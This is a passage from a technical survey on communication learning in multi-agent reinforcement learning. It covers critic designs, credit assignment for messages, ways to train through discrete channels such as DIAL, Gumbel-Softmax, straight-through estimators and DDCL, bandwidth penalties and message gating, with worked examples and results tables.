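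Suppose $w = 0$ and $v = 0.5$ in the number game, so every message and every answer is 0. The sender's true gradient is $2v(1 - vw) = 1$. An exact local critic for the receiver takes only the message and the answer as input. The message contains no information about $s$, so the critic's value for an answer $a$ is $-(a^2 + 1)$. Its slope at $a = 0$ is zero, so the gradient that reaches the sender is also zero.

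A centralised critic that receives $s$ has the slope $-2(0 - s) = 2s$. Multiplying by $v = 0.5$ and $\partial m / \partial w = s$ gives the correct gradient of 1. Giving the critic the sender's information matters most at this stage, before the messages contain any of it. A3C2 can use a local critic because its updates also include the actual rewards.

### Critics that see only the state

The full state is a popular input to the critic because it is compact and accurate. But several histories can lead to the same state, and a state-only critic gives them all the same average value, even if the agents will act differently depending on their histories. Lyu and colleagues prove that the resulting bias in the policy gradient can be arbitrarily large.

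The problem is clear with messages, because they change what a receiver knows without changing the environment. Suppose the receiver in the number game answers one step after the message, with $w = v = 0.5$ and $s = 1$. The sender tries 0.3 and 0.7 equally often, and these messages earn $-0.7225$ and $-0.4225$ respectively. A common one-step update scores a message by how much the critic's estimate rises after it. A state-only critic gives the estimate $-0.5725$ after either message, since $s$ is still 1, so neither message appears better. If the critic also takes the receiver's history, which now includes the message, its estimate is 0.15 above average after 0.7 and 0.15 below average after 0.3.

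An algorithm can avoid this failure by including undelivered messages in the state, or by using rewards from later steps in the update. Even then, the state would not show what a receiver with memory had learned from an earlier message.

Lyu and colleagues advise against state-only critics in partially observable tasks where agents must actively gather information. They recommend giving the critic both the histories and the state, which removes the bias. In theory this increases the variance further, but they found the trade-off usually worthwhile in practice. The critics did not differ significantly on most of their benchmark tasks, partly because popular benchmarks often have little partial observability. Local critics did best in environments that favour stable policies.

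### Critics that read random messages

Critics can also exchange messages with each other during training, an arrangement that Zhu, Dastani and Wang study in *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The actors never receive these messages, so the messages can help train them but don't give them a protocol to use after training. Each critic estimates $Q_i(h_i, a_i, m_{-i})$, where the other agents draw their messages $m_{-i}$ at random from distributions that depend on their own histories and actions.

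Their first theorem assumes that every message correctly represents the sender's history and action, and that the receiver can decode it perfectly. They show that averaging the critic's value over the random messages then gives the centralised value:

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}_m\big[\,Q_i(h_i, a_i, m_{-i})\,\big].$$

The two critics therefore give the same average gradient, and their variances differ by

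$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}}\Big[\Big(\mathbb{E}_m[Q_i^2] - \big(\mathbb{E}_m[Q_i]\big)^2\Big)\, \lVert \nabla \log \pi_i \rVert^2\Big] \ge 0.$$

Jensen's inequality ensures that the average of a square is at least the square of the average, so the inner difference cannot be negative. For example, suppose the centralised value is 1 and the critic gives 0 for one of two equally likely messages and 2 for the other. The average is still 1, but the average square is 2 instead of 1. The gradient's variance is therefore at least as high as with a centralised critic.

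The assumption also limits the result. If two messages both reveal the same history and action perfectly, an exact critic should give them the same value, so the extra variance is zero. It is positive only if the critic's value changes with irrelevant differences between messages. Messages that leave out information can instead reduce the variance. If the message is empty, the critic becomes an ordinary local one, which has lower variance than a centralised critic according to Lyu and colleagues.

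A second theorem covers noisy messages, where the noise sometimes swaps the success and failure rewards. A correction keeps the average reward correct but increases the variance. With rewards of 1 and 0 and an error rate of 20%, the corrected rewards are 1.33 and $-0.33$. When the true reward is 1, the corrected rewards average 1 but have a variance of 0.44. The same step with Jensen's inequality shows that the gradient's variance is at least as high as with a noise-free centralised critic.

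#### A baseline for each message

To reduce the variance, Zhu, Dastani and Wang subtract a baseline that depends on the messages:

$$b_i^*(h_i, m_{-i}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{a_i}\big[\,Q_i(h_i, a_i, m_{-i})\, S\,\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{a_i}[S]}, \qquad S = \lVert \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \rVert^2.$$

The baseline doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged. The baseline gives more weight to actions that would cause large updates, and these are often rare actions.

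Suppose an agent goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and for a certain message the critic values these actions at 10 and 5. The average value is 9, but the optimal baseline is 6. The gradient for the score that determines the probability of going left averages 0.8 whatever the baseline. Its variance is 5.76 without a baseline, 1.44 with a baseline of 9 and zero with a baseline of 6.

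They also add a regulariser, an extra term that penalises the actor's policy for differing from one that favours actions with high critic values. It reduces the mismatch that arises because the critic estimates values for agents that receive messages, while the experience comes from actors that never receive any.

The table gives median success rates in percent on four StarCraft maps and two versions of Traffic Junction, where cars must avoid collisions. IPPO-Comm is IPPO with critics that exchange messages. MAPPO and the transformer-based MAT use centralised critics.

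| Task | MAPPO | MAT | IPPO-Comm | With baseline | With regulariser | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft 1o_10b_vs_1r | 21.5 | 58.0 | 2.9 | 27.6 | 1.5 | 42.9 |
| StarCraft 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 65.9 | 4.1 | 29.2 | 49.3 | 25.6 | 70.9 |
| StarCraft 5m_vs_6m | 32.5 | 3.1 | 22.2 | 70.3 | 33.2 | 72.8 |
| StarCraft 6h_vs_8z | 33.9 | 13.5 | 35.5 | 37.3 | 35.8 | 56.4 |
| Traffic Junction, medium | 71.8 | 72.5 | 70.4 | 69.4 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
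| Traffic Junction, hard | 57.4 | 57.8 | 58.2 | 61.0 | 60.1 | 64.2 |

The baseline accounted for most of the gain on 5m_vs_6m, while the gain on 6h_vs_8z required both additions. The improvements on Traffic Junction were small. On 1o_10b_vs_1r, where one unit has to find an enemy for ten attackers, MAT remained clearly better. The additions also helped GAAC, another method with communicating critics, although on 6h_vs_8z GAAC did better with the baseline alone (34.9%) than with both (25.3%).

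The experiments only partly support the variance theorems. Zhu, Dastani and Wang measured how much the gradient's size varied across eight runs, which is not quite the variance in the theorems. IPPO-Comm varied less than MAPPO on three of the six tasks, and GAAC did so on one. With both additions, IPPO-Comm varied less than MAPPO on all six, for example 0.46 against 2.4 on 5m_vs_6m.

### Credit for a single message

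A shared reward doesn't show which agent deserves credit for it. COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, addresses this by comparing an agent's action with its alternatives while keeping the teammates' actions fixed:

$$A_i = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid o_i)\, Q\big(s, (a_i', a_{-i})\big).$$

The sum is the average value of the agent's possible actions, weighted by their probability under its policy. A positive advantage $A_i$ means that the chosen action was better than this average.

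Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Communicate Using Counterfactual Reasoning*, extended the comparison to messages with an algorithm called MACC. Their agents send binary messages that arrive one step later. MACC doesn't learn a separate critic for messages, because a message's value changes whenever the receivers' policies change. Instead, it calculates the value from the action critic and the receivers' current policies:

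$$Q_c(m) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}'} \pi(\mathbf{a}' \mid \mathbf{o}', m)\, Q(s', \mathbf{a}'),$$

where $s'$, $\mathbf{o}'$ and $\mathbf{a}'$ are the state, observations and actions at the next step. A second term accounts for the message's effect on other agents' messages.

For example, suppose the target in a speaker-listener task is red, and the action critic gives 10 for moving to red, 2 for green and 0 for blue. The speaker can send A, B or C.

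| Message | Speaker's probability | Listener moves to red / green / blue | Message value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 | 7.4 | +3.96 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.2 | 3.2 | −0.24 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.8 | 1.2 | −2.24 |

The value of A is $0.7 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 7.4$. Weighting the three messages' values by the speaker's probabilities gives the baseline, 3.44. If the speaker sends B and the listener happens to move to red, an update based on that single outcome would reward B for the listener's lucky choice. MACC instead averages over the listener's possible responses and gives B a slightly negative advantage.

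If the listener swaps its responses to A and B, the values of A and B change immediately, without any new experience. MACC therefore avoids the outdated message values that can misdirect learning in MADDPG, although its action critic can still become outdated. But if the listener ignores the messages, every message has the same value, so every advantage is zero. To counter this, Vanneste and colleagues add a "social loss" that encourages agents to respond to messages.

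The exact calculation covers every combination of the receivers' actions. With five actions each, four receivers have 625 combinations and eight have 390,625. One of MACC's approximations samples some of these combinations instead. Its variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples. MACC did better than MADDPG and COMA in four tasks from the particle environment.

### Critics factored by agent

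Another way to assign credit is to build the team's value from one estimate per agent. *Continuous Communication with Factorized Policy Gradients in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2023) does this in CCFPG, a method for continuous actions and messages. Each agent $i$ has a local critic $Q_i(\tau_i, a_i)$, where $\tau_i$ is the agent's history. A mixing network from the QMIX algorithm combines the local values into a team value $Q_{\text{team}}$. The network also takes the state as input, and it never lowers the team value when a local value rises.

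A sender's gradient through receiver $i$ then has four factors:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{team}}}{\partial Q_i}\,\frac{\partial Q_i}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial m}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}.$$

The first factor gives more weight to receivers whose local values matter more to the team. CCFPG also uses attention to combine incoming messages, which scales the sender's gradient as in TarMAC. In tests on a continuous predator-prey game and a simulated running robot, CCFPG learned faster or performed better than other communication methods.

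However, the local critics don't take messages as input, so they can lack the information that a message should provide. In the number game, the true slope for an answer of 0.5 is $+1$ when $s = 1$ and $-3$ when $s = -1$. A local critic that doesn't receive $s$ has only one slope at 0.5. The mixing network can use $s$ to change the size of that slope but not its sign, so the combined critic's slope can't be correct for both values of $s$. The problem is worst early in training, when the receiver's answers don't yet depend on $s$. Later, the answer may reveal $s$ to the local critic.

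Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues argue in *Distributed Critics using Counterfactual Value Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that if each critic receives only one agent's observation, the critics cannot represent every team value, even when the observations together reveal the whole state. Giving every critic all the observations and actions removes this limitation, since each of the $n$ critics could learn $Q/n$, where $Q$ is the team value. But it also gives up the smaller inputs that make factoring attractive. Their method lets the critics exchange observations and actions during training and learn which teammates matter.

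### When the critic knows more than the actors

A centralised critic may reward behaviour that depends on information the actors won't have. *TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues, 2026) measures this information gap in teams that don't exchange messages. Its critic makes two estimates for each agent, one from the full state and one without the information the agent lacks. The gap is the difference in how much of the variation in returns the two estimates explain.

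When agents searched for targets with short-range sensors, the full-state estimate explained 39 to 41 percentage points more of the variation. The gap was 17 to 19 points both with noisy observations and in a firefighting task where agents and fires came and went. Messages could close part of this gap. For example, a firefighter doesn't observe how much suppressant a teammate has left, but the teammate could send this information. The agents couldn't communicate the refill probability, because none of them observes it.

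TANDEM trains each actor on the restricted estimate as long as both estimates agree on whether an action was better or worse than expected. If they disagree, it mixes in the full-state estimate:

$$\hat{A} = \chi\, \hat{A}_{\text{full}} + (1 - \chi)\, \hat{A}_{\text{restricted}}.$$

The weight $\chi$ is zero when the estimates have the same sign and otherwise grows with the size of the disagreement. With a full-state advantage of 2, a restricted advantage of $-1$ and $\chi = 0.76$, the actor trains on an advantage of about 1.28. The estimates disagreed in 17% to 26% of cases on the six tasks designed to have a gap.

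After training, TANDEM had the highest return on eight of nine tasks, including three controls that remove or reduce the gap. On the larger search task, it scored 6.91 and MAPPO scored 5.48. But a version of TANDEM that always used the full-state estimate scored 9.10 on that task and was not significantly worse than TANDEM on any task. A version that always used the restricted estimate was significantly worse than TANDEM on only one task, which involved firefighting (272.6 against 290.1). The experiments therefore don't show that actors benefit from training with less central information.

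TANDEM's advantage over MAPPO may partly come from its critic's network. In two controls, both estimates used the same information and $\chi$ was always zero, yet TANDEM still scored higher (41.16 against 39.19 and 48.00 against 42.40). Saleh Abadi and colleagues also trained each method with only one random seed, so the significance tests compare individual trained policies and don't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

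## Training through a channel that carries only bits

A gradient can reach the sender through the critic or through the receiver's policy, but both routes need a message that can change by a small amount. A digital radio link carries bits, so the sender has to convert each real number into one of a limited set of symbols. If it does this by rounding, the obvious method, a small change in the number usually leaves the symbol unchanged and occasionally makes it jump to another. The derivative of rounding is therefore zero almost everywhere, which makes the sender's whole gradient zero.

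Training with real-valued messages and rounding them only afterwards can make communication useless or harmful, as the number game shows. With $w = 0.5$ and $v = 2$, the message is $0.5s$, the answer is $s$ and the team earns the maximum of 0. If the channel then carries only the message's sign, the receiver gets $+1$ or $-1$ and answers $2s$, so the team earns $-(2s - s)^2 = -1$, the same as with no communication. The pair $w = 1/3$ and $v = 3$ is also perfect with real numbers, but earns $-4$ after rounding, which is worse than not communicating. The sign still contains everything the receiver needs, but the team fails because the receiver has adjusted to the size of the messages, which the channel removes.

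RIAL treats each message as a discrete action, so it does not need the missing derivative, but it must learn by trial and error. Other methods keep a gradient, either by making the messages easy to round or by using a more useful substitute for the derivative of rounding.

### Noise that pushes messages to the extremes

DIAL trains with real-valued messages and adds noise to them. If the sender's network outputs $x$, the message is

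$$m = \operatorname{logistic}(x + n), \quad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

during training, where the logistic function $1/(1 + e^{-x})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. After training, the message is 1 if $x > 0$ and 0 otherwise.

The logistic curve is steepest in the middle, so noise changes the message most there. With $\sigma = 2$, noise of one standard deviation in either direction turns $x = 0$ into a message of 0.12 or 0.88. The same noise turns $x = 6$ into 0.982 or 0.9997. The sender can communicate reliably only by making $x$ strongly positive or strongly negative, and the gradient from the receiver's errors moves $x$ that way. In the switch riddle, Foerster and colleagues found that messages clustered in the middle of the range without noise, but with noise they split into two groups that rounding changes very little.

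The noise also limits how much a message can contain. The logistic function has a usable range of about 10 units of $x$. Foerster and colleagues estimate that values must be six standard deviations apart for the receiver to distinguish them reliably, so $\sigma = 2$ leaves room for only about two values, or one bit. With less noise, the sender can encode extra information in intermediate values, which rounding then destroys. In the multi-step digit game with $\sigma = 0.5$, agents that could exchange only one bit kept about 70% of their training reward after rounding, because part of that reward had depended on packing more than one bit into the message, while agents that could exchange four bits, enough to identify a digit, lost nothing.

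DIAL's gradient is exact for the noisy, real-valued channel on which the agents train. Replacing that channel with a binary one after training introduces an error, whose size depends on how well the noise has separated the messages.

### Gumbel-Softmax

A sender that chooses among more than two symbols needs a different approximation. Gumbel-Softmax works as follows:

1. The sender's network gives each symbol $i$ a score $\zeta_i$.
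2. The algorithm adds independent random noise $g_i$ to each score, drawn from a Gumbel distribution. Picking the symbol with the highest total is then equivalent to drawing a symbol at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\zeta_i}$.
3. Picking the highest total has no useful derivative, so the algorithm computes a smooth mixture of the symbols instead:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\zeta_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\zeta_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

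The temperature $\tau$ controls how closely the mixture resembles a single symbol. If three symbols have totals of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.2 gives the first symbol a weight of 0.993.

The gradient is biased because it is computed for a mixture of symbols rather than the single symbol the sender will transmit. Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but makes the gradients extremely large in some places and vanishingly small in others. Ahilan and Dayan describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. The receiver also trains on mixtures that it will never receive over a digital channel.

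### Straight-through estimators

With a straight-through estimator, the sender sends a discrete symbol during training and uses the derivative of a smooth function only to compute the gradient. The simplest version rounds the message and treats the derivative of rounding as 1. The receiver learns from the same kind of message it will get after training, but the sender's gradient is no longer the gradient of the computation that produced the message.

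In the number game with $w = 0.5$, $v = 2$ and a channel that sends only the sign, the receiver answers 2 when $s = 1$. This is too large, so the critic's slope is $-2$. The receiver's gradient is also $-2$, which correctly lowers $v$. The sender's estimated gradient is $-2 \times 2 \times 1 = -4$, which would make the message smaller, but the channel cannot send a smaller message, so the true gradient for $w$ is zero. The table shows how both parameters change with a step size of 0.1.

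| Update | $w$ | $v$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.8 | −0.64 |
| 2 | −0.188 | 1.64 | −6.97 |
| 3 | 0.678 | 1.112 | −0.01 |

At the second update, the false gradient pushes $w$ below zero and reverses the sender's code, which had been correct. The agents recover at the next step, and $v$ then settles towards 1. Smaller steps for the sender would have avoided the reversal.

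Gumbel-Softmax also has a straight-through version, which transmits the symbol with the highest total but uses the derivative of the mixture. MADDPG uses this version. In *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG*, Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) inferred from the code that MADDPG's temperature is 1, and tested four alternative estimators on nine grid-world tasks. The best, Gapped Straight-Through, reduces the gradient's variance by replacing the Gumbel noise with two fixed adjustments to the scores. It raised returns by up to 55%. The agents in these tasks chose movements and sent no messages, but a critic's gradient with respect to a discrete message needs the same kind of estimator.

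### Noise that sender and receiver share

An unbiased gradient is possible even when the agents exchange real symbols throughout training. Freed, Sartoretti and Choset (2020), in *Communication Learning via Backpropagation in Discrete Channels with Unknown Noise*, achieved this with a method now called differentiable discrete communication learning, or DDCL. The sender and receiver run the same pseudorandom number generator from the same seed, so both know a noise value $\varepsilon$ that they never transmit. To send a signal $z$ using bins of width $\delta$, they follow these steps:

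1. Both agents draw the same $\varepsilon$, uniformly between $-\delta/2$ and $\delta/2$.
2. The sender adds the noise and transmits the number of the bin that contains the result: $m = \lfloor (z + \varepsilon)/\delta \rfloor$.
3. The receiver takes the centre of that bin and subtracts the noise: $\hat{z} = \delta\,(m + \tfrac{1}{2}) - \varepsilon$.

Suppose the signal is 0.37, the bin width is 0.25 and the noise is 0.05. The sum is 0.42, which lies in the bin from 0.25 to 0.5, so the sender transmits the symbol 1. The centre of this bin is 0.375, and subtracting 0.05 gives a reconstruction of 0.325, an error of $-0.045$. If the noise were $-0.10$, the symbol would still be 1, but the reconstruction would be 0.475 and the error $+0.105$.

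The error $e = \hat{z} - z$ equals the distance from the noisy signal to the centre of its bin. Because the noise covers exactly one bin width, the noisy signal is equally likely to fall anywhere within a bin, whatever the value of $z$. The error is therefore uniform between $-\delta/2$ and $\delta/2$ and independent of the signal. The whole process of encoding, sending and decoding is equivalent to

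$$\hat{z} = z + e, \qquad \frac{\partial \hat{z}}{\partial z} = 1.$$

The derivative of 1 is an average over the noise, so it is consistent with the zero derivative of rounding. If $\varepsilon$ stays fixed, a tiny change in $z$ usually leaves the symbol and the reconstruction unchanged. But raising $z$ by 0.01 moves the noisy signal into the next bin for 4% of the possible noise values, and each time the reconstruction jumps by 0.25. The average change is $0.04 \times 0.25 = 0.01$, which equals the change in $z$. A straight-through estimator also uses a derivative of 1, but only as an approximation. In DDCL this derivative gives the correct average gradient, provided that the receiver's network uses only $\hat{z}$ and not the symbol or the noise separately.

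The price is that the noise remains after training, and so do the synchronised random number generators.

Freed and colleagues tested DDCL with an actor-critic algorithm whose critic observed the full state. Two agents on a $10 \times 10$ grid each had to reach a goal that only the other could see. They could send 40 bits per step, as ten symbols with 16 possible values each. DDCL learned almost as fast as a team with real-valued messages and far better than one that treated the bits as actions. Identifying one of 100 cells takes about 6.6 bits, and performance fell only slightly when the message shrank to ten bits or even five, but it collapsed at two. In a second task, where agents had to search for their goals, DDCL beat a team without communication but got stuck at a worse solution than the team with real-valued messages. Freed and colleagues suspect that 16 values per symbol were too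 coarse.

Another problem arises when the channel flips bits, because the errors may depend on which symbol is sent. Freed and colleagues scramble the symbols with a shared random permutation before transmission, which makes the errors independent of the signal again. They also represent the signal as a point on a circle. In the first task, with 5% to 10% of bits flipped, the team using their method learned more slowly and reached a worse result than it did without flipped bits, while the team that treated bits as actions failed completely. Neither approach learned reliably in the search task, even with 1% to 2% of bits flipped.

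### Which estimator works best

*An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues, 2022) compares five of these methods, not including DDCL, within the same DIAL-style algorithm. In its matrix task, each agent receives a number, sends one message to the others and then judges whether everyone received the same number. The team earns one point for each correct judgement, and guessing is right half the time. The simple version has three agents and four possible numbers, while the complex one has five agents and 256 numbers. In a third version, ten agents receive 0 or 1, and half the time the channel flips one bit of a message. The table gives returns in the last tenth of training, averaged over five runs.

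| Method | Simple matrix (maximum 3) | Complex matrix (maximum 5) | Matrix with bit errors (maximum 10) | Speaker-listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy logistic unit | 2.92 | 4.60 | 9.90 | −22.3 ± 4.5 |
| Noisy logistic unit, straight-through | 2.94 | 4.67 | 9.91 | −30.0 ± 9.4 |
| Plain straight-through | 3.00 | 4.97 | 5.14 | −32.2 ± 6.8 |
| Gumbel-Softmax | 2.69 | 4.59 | 9.89 | −21.5 ± 4.8 |
| Gumbel-Softmax, straight-through | 2.91 | 4.76 | 9.84 | −24.2 ± 5.2 |

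Plain straight-through was the best method on two tasks and the worst on the other two. It adds no noise, so even a small output from the sender's network produces a consistent bit. On the complex matrix task, it came close to the maximum after 5,000 training iterations. The other methods began to improve only after about 15,000, once the senders' outputs had grown large enough to stand out from the noise.

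The same noise also seems to help elsewhere. Vanneste and colleagues think this is because it lets the speaker explore different messages in the speaker-listener task and prepares agents for bit errors. Agents trained with the noise found codes in which flipping one bit usually did not turn the message for one number into the message for the other. Agents trained with plain straight-through sent the same message for both numbers and did no better than guessing.

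Vanneste and colleagues recommend the noisy logistic unit, its straight-through version or straight-through Gumbel-Softmax for general use. The case for the straight-through version of the noisy logistic unit is weak, since it did almost as badly as plain straight-through on the speaker-listener task. The differences on that task are also uncertain, because there were five runs and the standard deviations were large. All the gradients came through the receivers, so the ranking might differ for gradients from a centralised critic.

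### Charging the sender for bits

In DDCL, the sender can reduce the effect of the noise by using larger signals. Suppose the agents in the number game use bins of width $\delta$ and place no limit on the signal. The expected reward becomes

$$J = -(vw - 1)^2 - \frac{v^2 \delta^2}{12},$$

where the second term comes from the reconstruction error. With $\delta = 1$ and $w = v = 1$, the noise costs 0.083. With $w = 2$ and $v = 0.5$, it costs only 0.021, but the signals are twice as large and need higher-numbered symbols, which take more bits to write down.

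Kapoor and colleagues turned this relationship into a bandwidth cost. The original DDCL accepted only signals between 0 and 1, and their 2025 extension accepts any real number. They derive the cost in three steps:

1. A signed whole number $m$ needs at most about $\log_2(2|m| + 1)$ bits, so the symbol 0 costs nothing.
2. The average size of the symbol is roughly $|z|/\delta$.
3. The average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so the expected length is at most about

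$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{2|z|}{\delta} + 1\right).$$

With bins of width 0.25, a signal of 0.37 takes 2.0 bits and a signal of 3 takes 4.6. This formula has a derivative with respect to $z$, unlike the actual number of bits. The algorithm adds up the formula's values over all numbers, links and time steps, multiplies the total by a weight $\lambda$ and adds the result to the usual loss. The sender then gets one gradient from the task and another that shrinks its signals.

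The published formulas are inconsistent. The appendix adds half a bin before rounding down, which agrees with step 2, but keeps the original decoder. In the worked example, this combination would give symbol 2 and a reconstruction of 0.575, an error larger than half a bin. With that encoder, the receiver should compute $\delta m - \varepsilon$, which gives 0.45.

#### Short messages for common goals

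Kapoor and colleagues examined the resulting code in a small task where a speaker sees a goal on an $8 \times 8$ grid and a listener has to go there. The goal appears in only six cells, with probabilities from 51.5% to 0.3%. They trained the agents with MAPPO, and the listener reached the goal every time.

The speaker used 0.25 bits on average for the commonest goal and 15.98 for the rarest. The pattern resembles Morse code, where the commonest letters have the shortest signals. But the overall mean was 4.75 bits, compared with an entropy of about 1.81 bits, which is the theoretical minimum average for a standard code with these probabilities. Kapoor and colleagues give several reasons for the gap:

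- The agents minimise an upper bound on the message length, and the shortest messages under the bound need not be the shortest in fact.
- The cost depends on the size of the signal, whereas an ideal code depends only on how often each goal occurs. The network has to learn to map common goals to small signals, and it tends to give neighbouring cells similar ones.
- The speaker saw the commonest goal in more than 25,000 episodes and the rarest in only 52, so it had little opportunity to shorten the rare messages.

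They compare the result with a fixed six-bit code, which can number all 64 cells. Only six goals occur, so a fixed code for them would need just three bits, and a standard variable-length code would average 1.84 bits. The learned code is therefore inefficient overall, although it is very short for the most common goal.

Increasing the weight $\lambda$ increases the compression. At $10^{-5}$, the speaker used about 110 bits per episode. At $5 \times 10^{-4}$ it used 90, still with perfect success. At $8 \times 10^{-3}$ it used only a few bits, and success fell to about 55%.

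#### Savings in larger systems

Kapoor and colleagues then added DDCL to four existing communication algorithms: IC3Net, TarMAC, GA-Comm and MAGIC. They also added it to a plain Transformer, the general-purpose architecture behind most language models, which they trained with MAPPO without any specialised communication design. The table compares each system with the same system using 32-bit numbers, on two versions each of Traffic Junction, a predator-prey game and simulated football. The changes in success are relative.

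| System | Reduction in bits | Significant changes in success |
|---|---|---|
| IC3Net | 10 to 47 times | +6.0% in hard Traffic Junction; a large gain in one football task |
| TarMAC | 9 to 17 times | −5.8% in hard Traffic Junction |
| GA-Comm | 10 to 15 times | None |
| MAGIC | 10 to 20 times | None |
| Transformer | 5,100 to 182,000 times | −9.7% in hard predator-prey |

The savings are clear, but most of the effects on success are too uncertain to interpret with five runs per system. IC3Net's reported football gain of 467% is unreliable because it lies outside its own 95% confidence interval of 12% to 428%.

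A fairer test compares DDCL with messages rounded to a fixed number of bits and trained with a straight-through estimator. In hard predator-prey, MAGIC's success rate with DDCL was more than double its rate with 4, 8 or 16 bits per number. In hard Traffic Junction, however, TarMAC did 6.9% worse with DDCL than with 4-bit numbers.

The Transformer was competitive with the specialised systems and often better. In hard predator-prey, it had the highest success rate of all the systems with DDCL while using far fewer bits. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that learning how precisely to communicate may matter more than hand-designed communication structures. The large savings in the table do not support this on their own, because they also reflect how much the 32-bit Transformer originally sent.

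### Limiting information instead of length

An older kind of penalty limits how much a message reveals about what the sender knows. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication*, used it in a method called IMAC, which trains with a centralised critic. The sender's network outputs a normal distribution and draws the message from it. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(m \mid h_i)\,\|\,p(m)\big)\big],$$

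where $h_i$ is the sender's input and $p(m)$ is a fixed normal distribution that doesn't depend on it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two distributions differ. A sender that transmits pure noise from $p$ pays nothing, and it pays more the further its messages depart from that noise. The average penalty is an upper bound on the information that the message contains about $h_i$. This approach is known as a variational information bottleneck.

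The bound can be loose. Suppose the sender in the number game uses a mean of $s$ and a standard deviation of 0.1, and $p$ is a standard normal distribution. The penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + 0.1^2 - 1 - \ln 0.1^2\big) \approx 2.31,$$

or 3.3 bits, although $s$ contains only one bit. Raising the standard deviation to 0.5 lowers the penalty to 1.2 bits but makes the message less reliable.

IMAC's messages also remain real numbers. Wang and colleagues argue that a channel with limited bandwidth can only carry messages of limited entropy, and that limiting a message's variance limits its entropy. After training, they simulate a narrow channel by reducing the variance of the messages without converting them to bits, so IMAC avoids the problem of rounding. DDCL, by contrast, sends symbols whose length one can count.

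In a navigation task, IMAC learned faster than TarMAC and two methods that restrict who may communicate. Reducing the variance harmed IMAC less than it harmed MADDPG with a communication channel, but MADDPG had trained without such a limit. In a predator-prey game, IMAC's predators scored higher than all others against four of the five prey teams. Moderate compression worked best because strong compression removed useful information and weak compression slowed learning.

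*Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combined this penalty with a strict limit on how many numbers a message may contain. Its agents matched or beat other methods with 67% to 83% fewer numbers per message. The penalty helped most when messages were 5% as long as the observations, and made little difference when messages were longer. The penalty also worked much better when the receivers used the compressed messages directly than when it applied to a side branch of the network. But fewer numbers do not necessarily mean fewer bits, because one real number can hold several bits, as DIAL's over-encoding shows.

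A centralised critic can also train messages to remain useful when the channel cuts them short. In *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth*, the sender produces 32 numbers in order, and the receivers may get only the first $k$. During training, the critic scores the team's action with the full messages and again with shortened ones. The sender's loss includes

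$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[\max(0,\; Q_{\text{full}} - Q_k)\big],$$

which encourages it to put the most valuable information first. The algorithm treats $Q_{\text{full}}$ as a constant here, so the sender cannot reduce the loss by making its full messages worse. When three simulated robots inspected objects with a quarter of each message, the average return was $-0.2$, compared with $-6.2$ for an IMAC-style penalty alone. With full messages, a simpler method called CommNet did slightly better ($-0.1$ against $-0.4$). The experiment used three training runs per method.

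Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, apply an information penalty to messages that are discrete symbols. The sender's network produces a vector, finds the nearest of 16 learned vectors and transmits that vector's index, which takes four bits. A straight-through estimator carries the gradient past this choice. The penalty applies to the vector the network produces before the choice, so it only approximates a penalty on the information in the symbol. They estimate that the symbol keeps 85% to 95% of the original vector's information.

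Their agents succeeded in 38.8% of episodes with 800 bits per episode. A team that always communicated succeeded in 35.2% with 2,800 bits, and a silent team succeeded in 13.8%. A learned gate that suppresses whole messages accounts for part of the reduction in bits, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the four-bit code.

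## Learning when to send and to whom

An agent can also save bandwidth by sending nothing. Many methods give each agent a gate, a small network that takes the agent's observation and outputs a probability $p$. The agent sends its message $m$ if $p > 0.5$. Otherwise it stays silent, and the receiver uses zeros in place of the message. Silence can also convey information. In the number game, a sender that transmits 1 for $s = +1$ and nothing for $s = -1$ needs only half as many messages, and a receiver that answers $2m - 1$ still earns the maximum.

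The gate is harder to train than the content of the messages. Its decision $g$ is either 0 or 1 and jumps at $p = 0.5$, so its derivative is zero everywhere else, as with rounding. A closed gate also stops the gradient for the content. With a gate in the original number game, the answer is $a = v g w s$, and the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w} = 2gv(1 - gvw), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial v} = 2gw(1 - gvw).$$

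Both are zero when $g = 0$, so the agents cannot improve a code while they are not using it.

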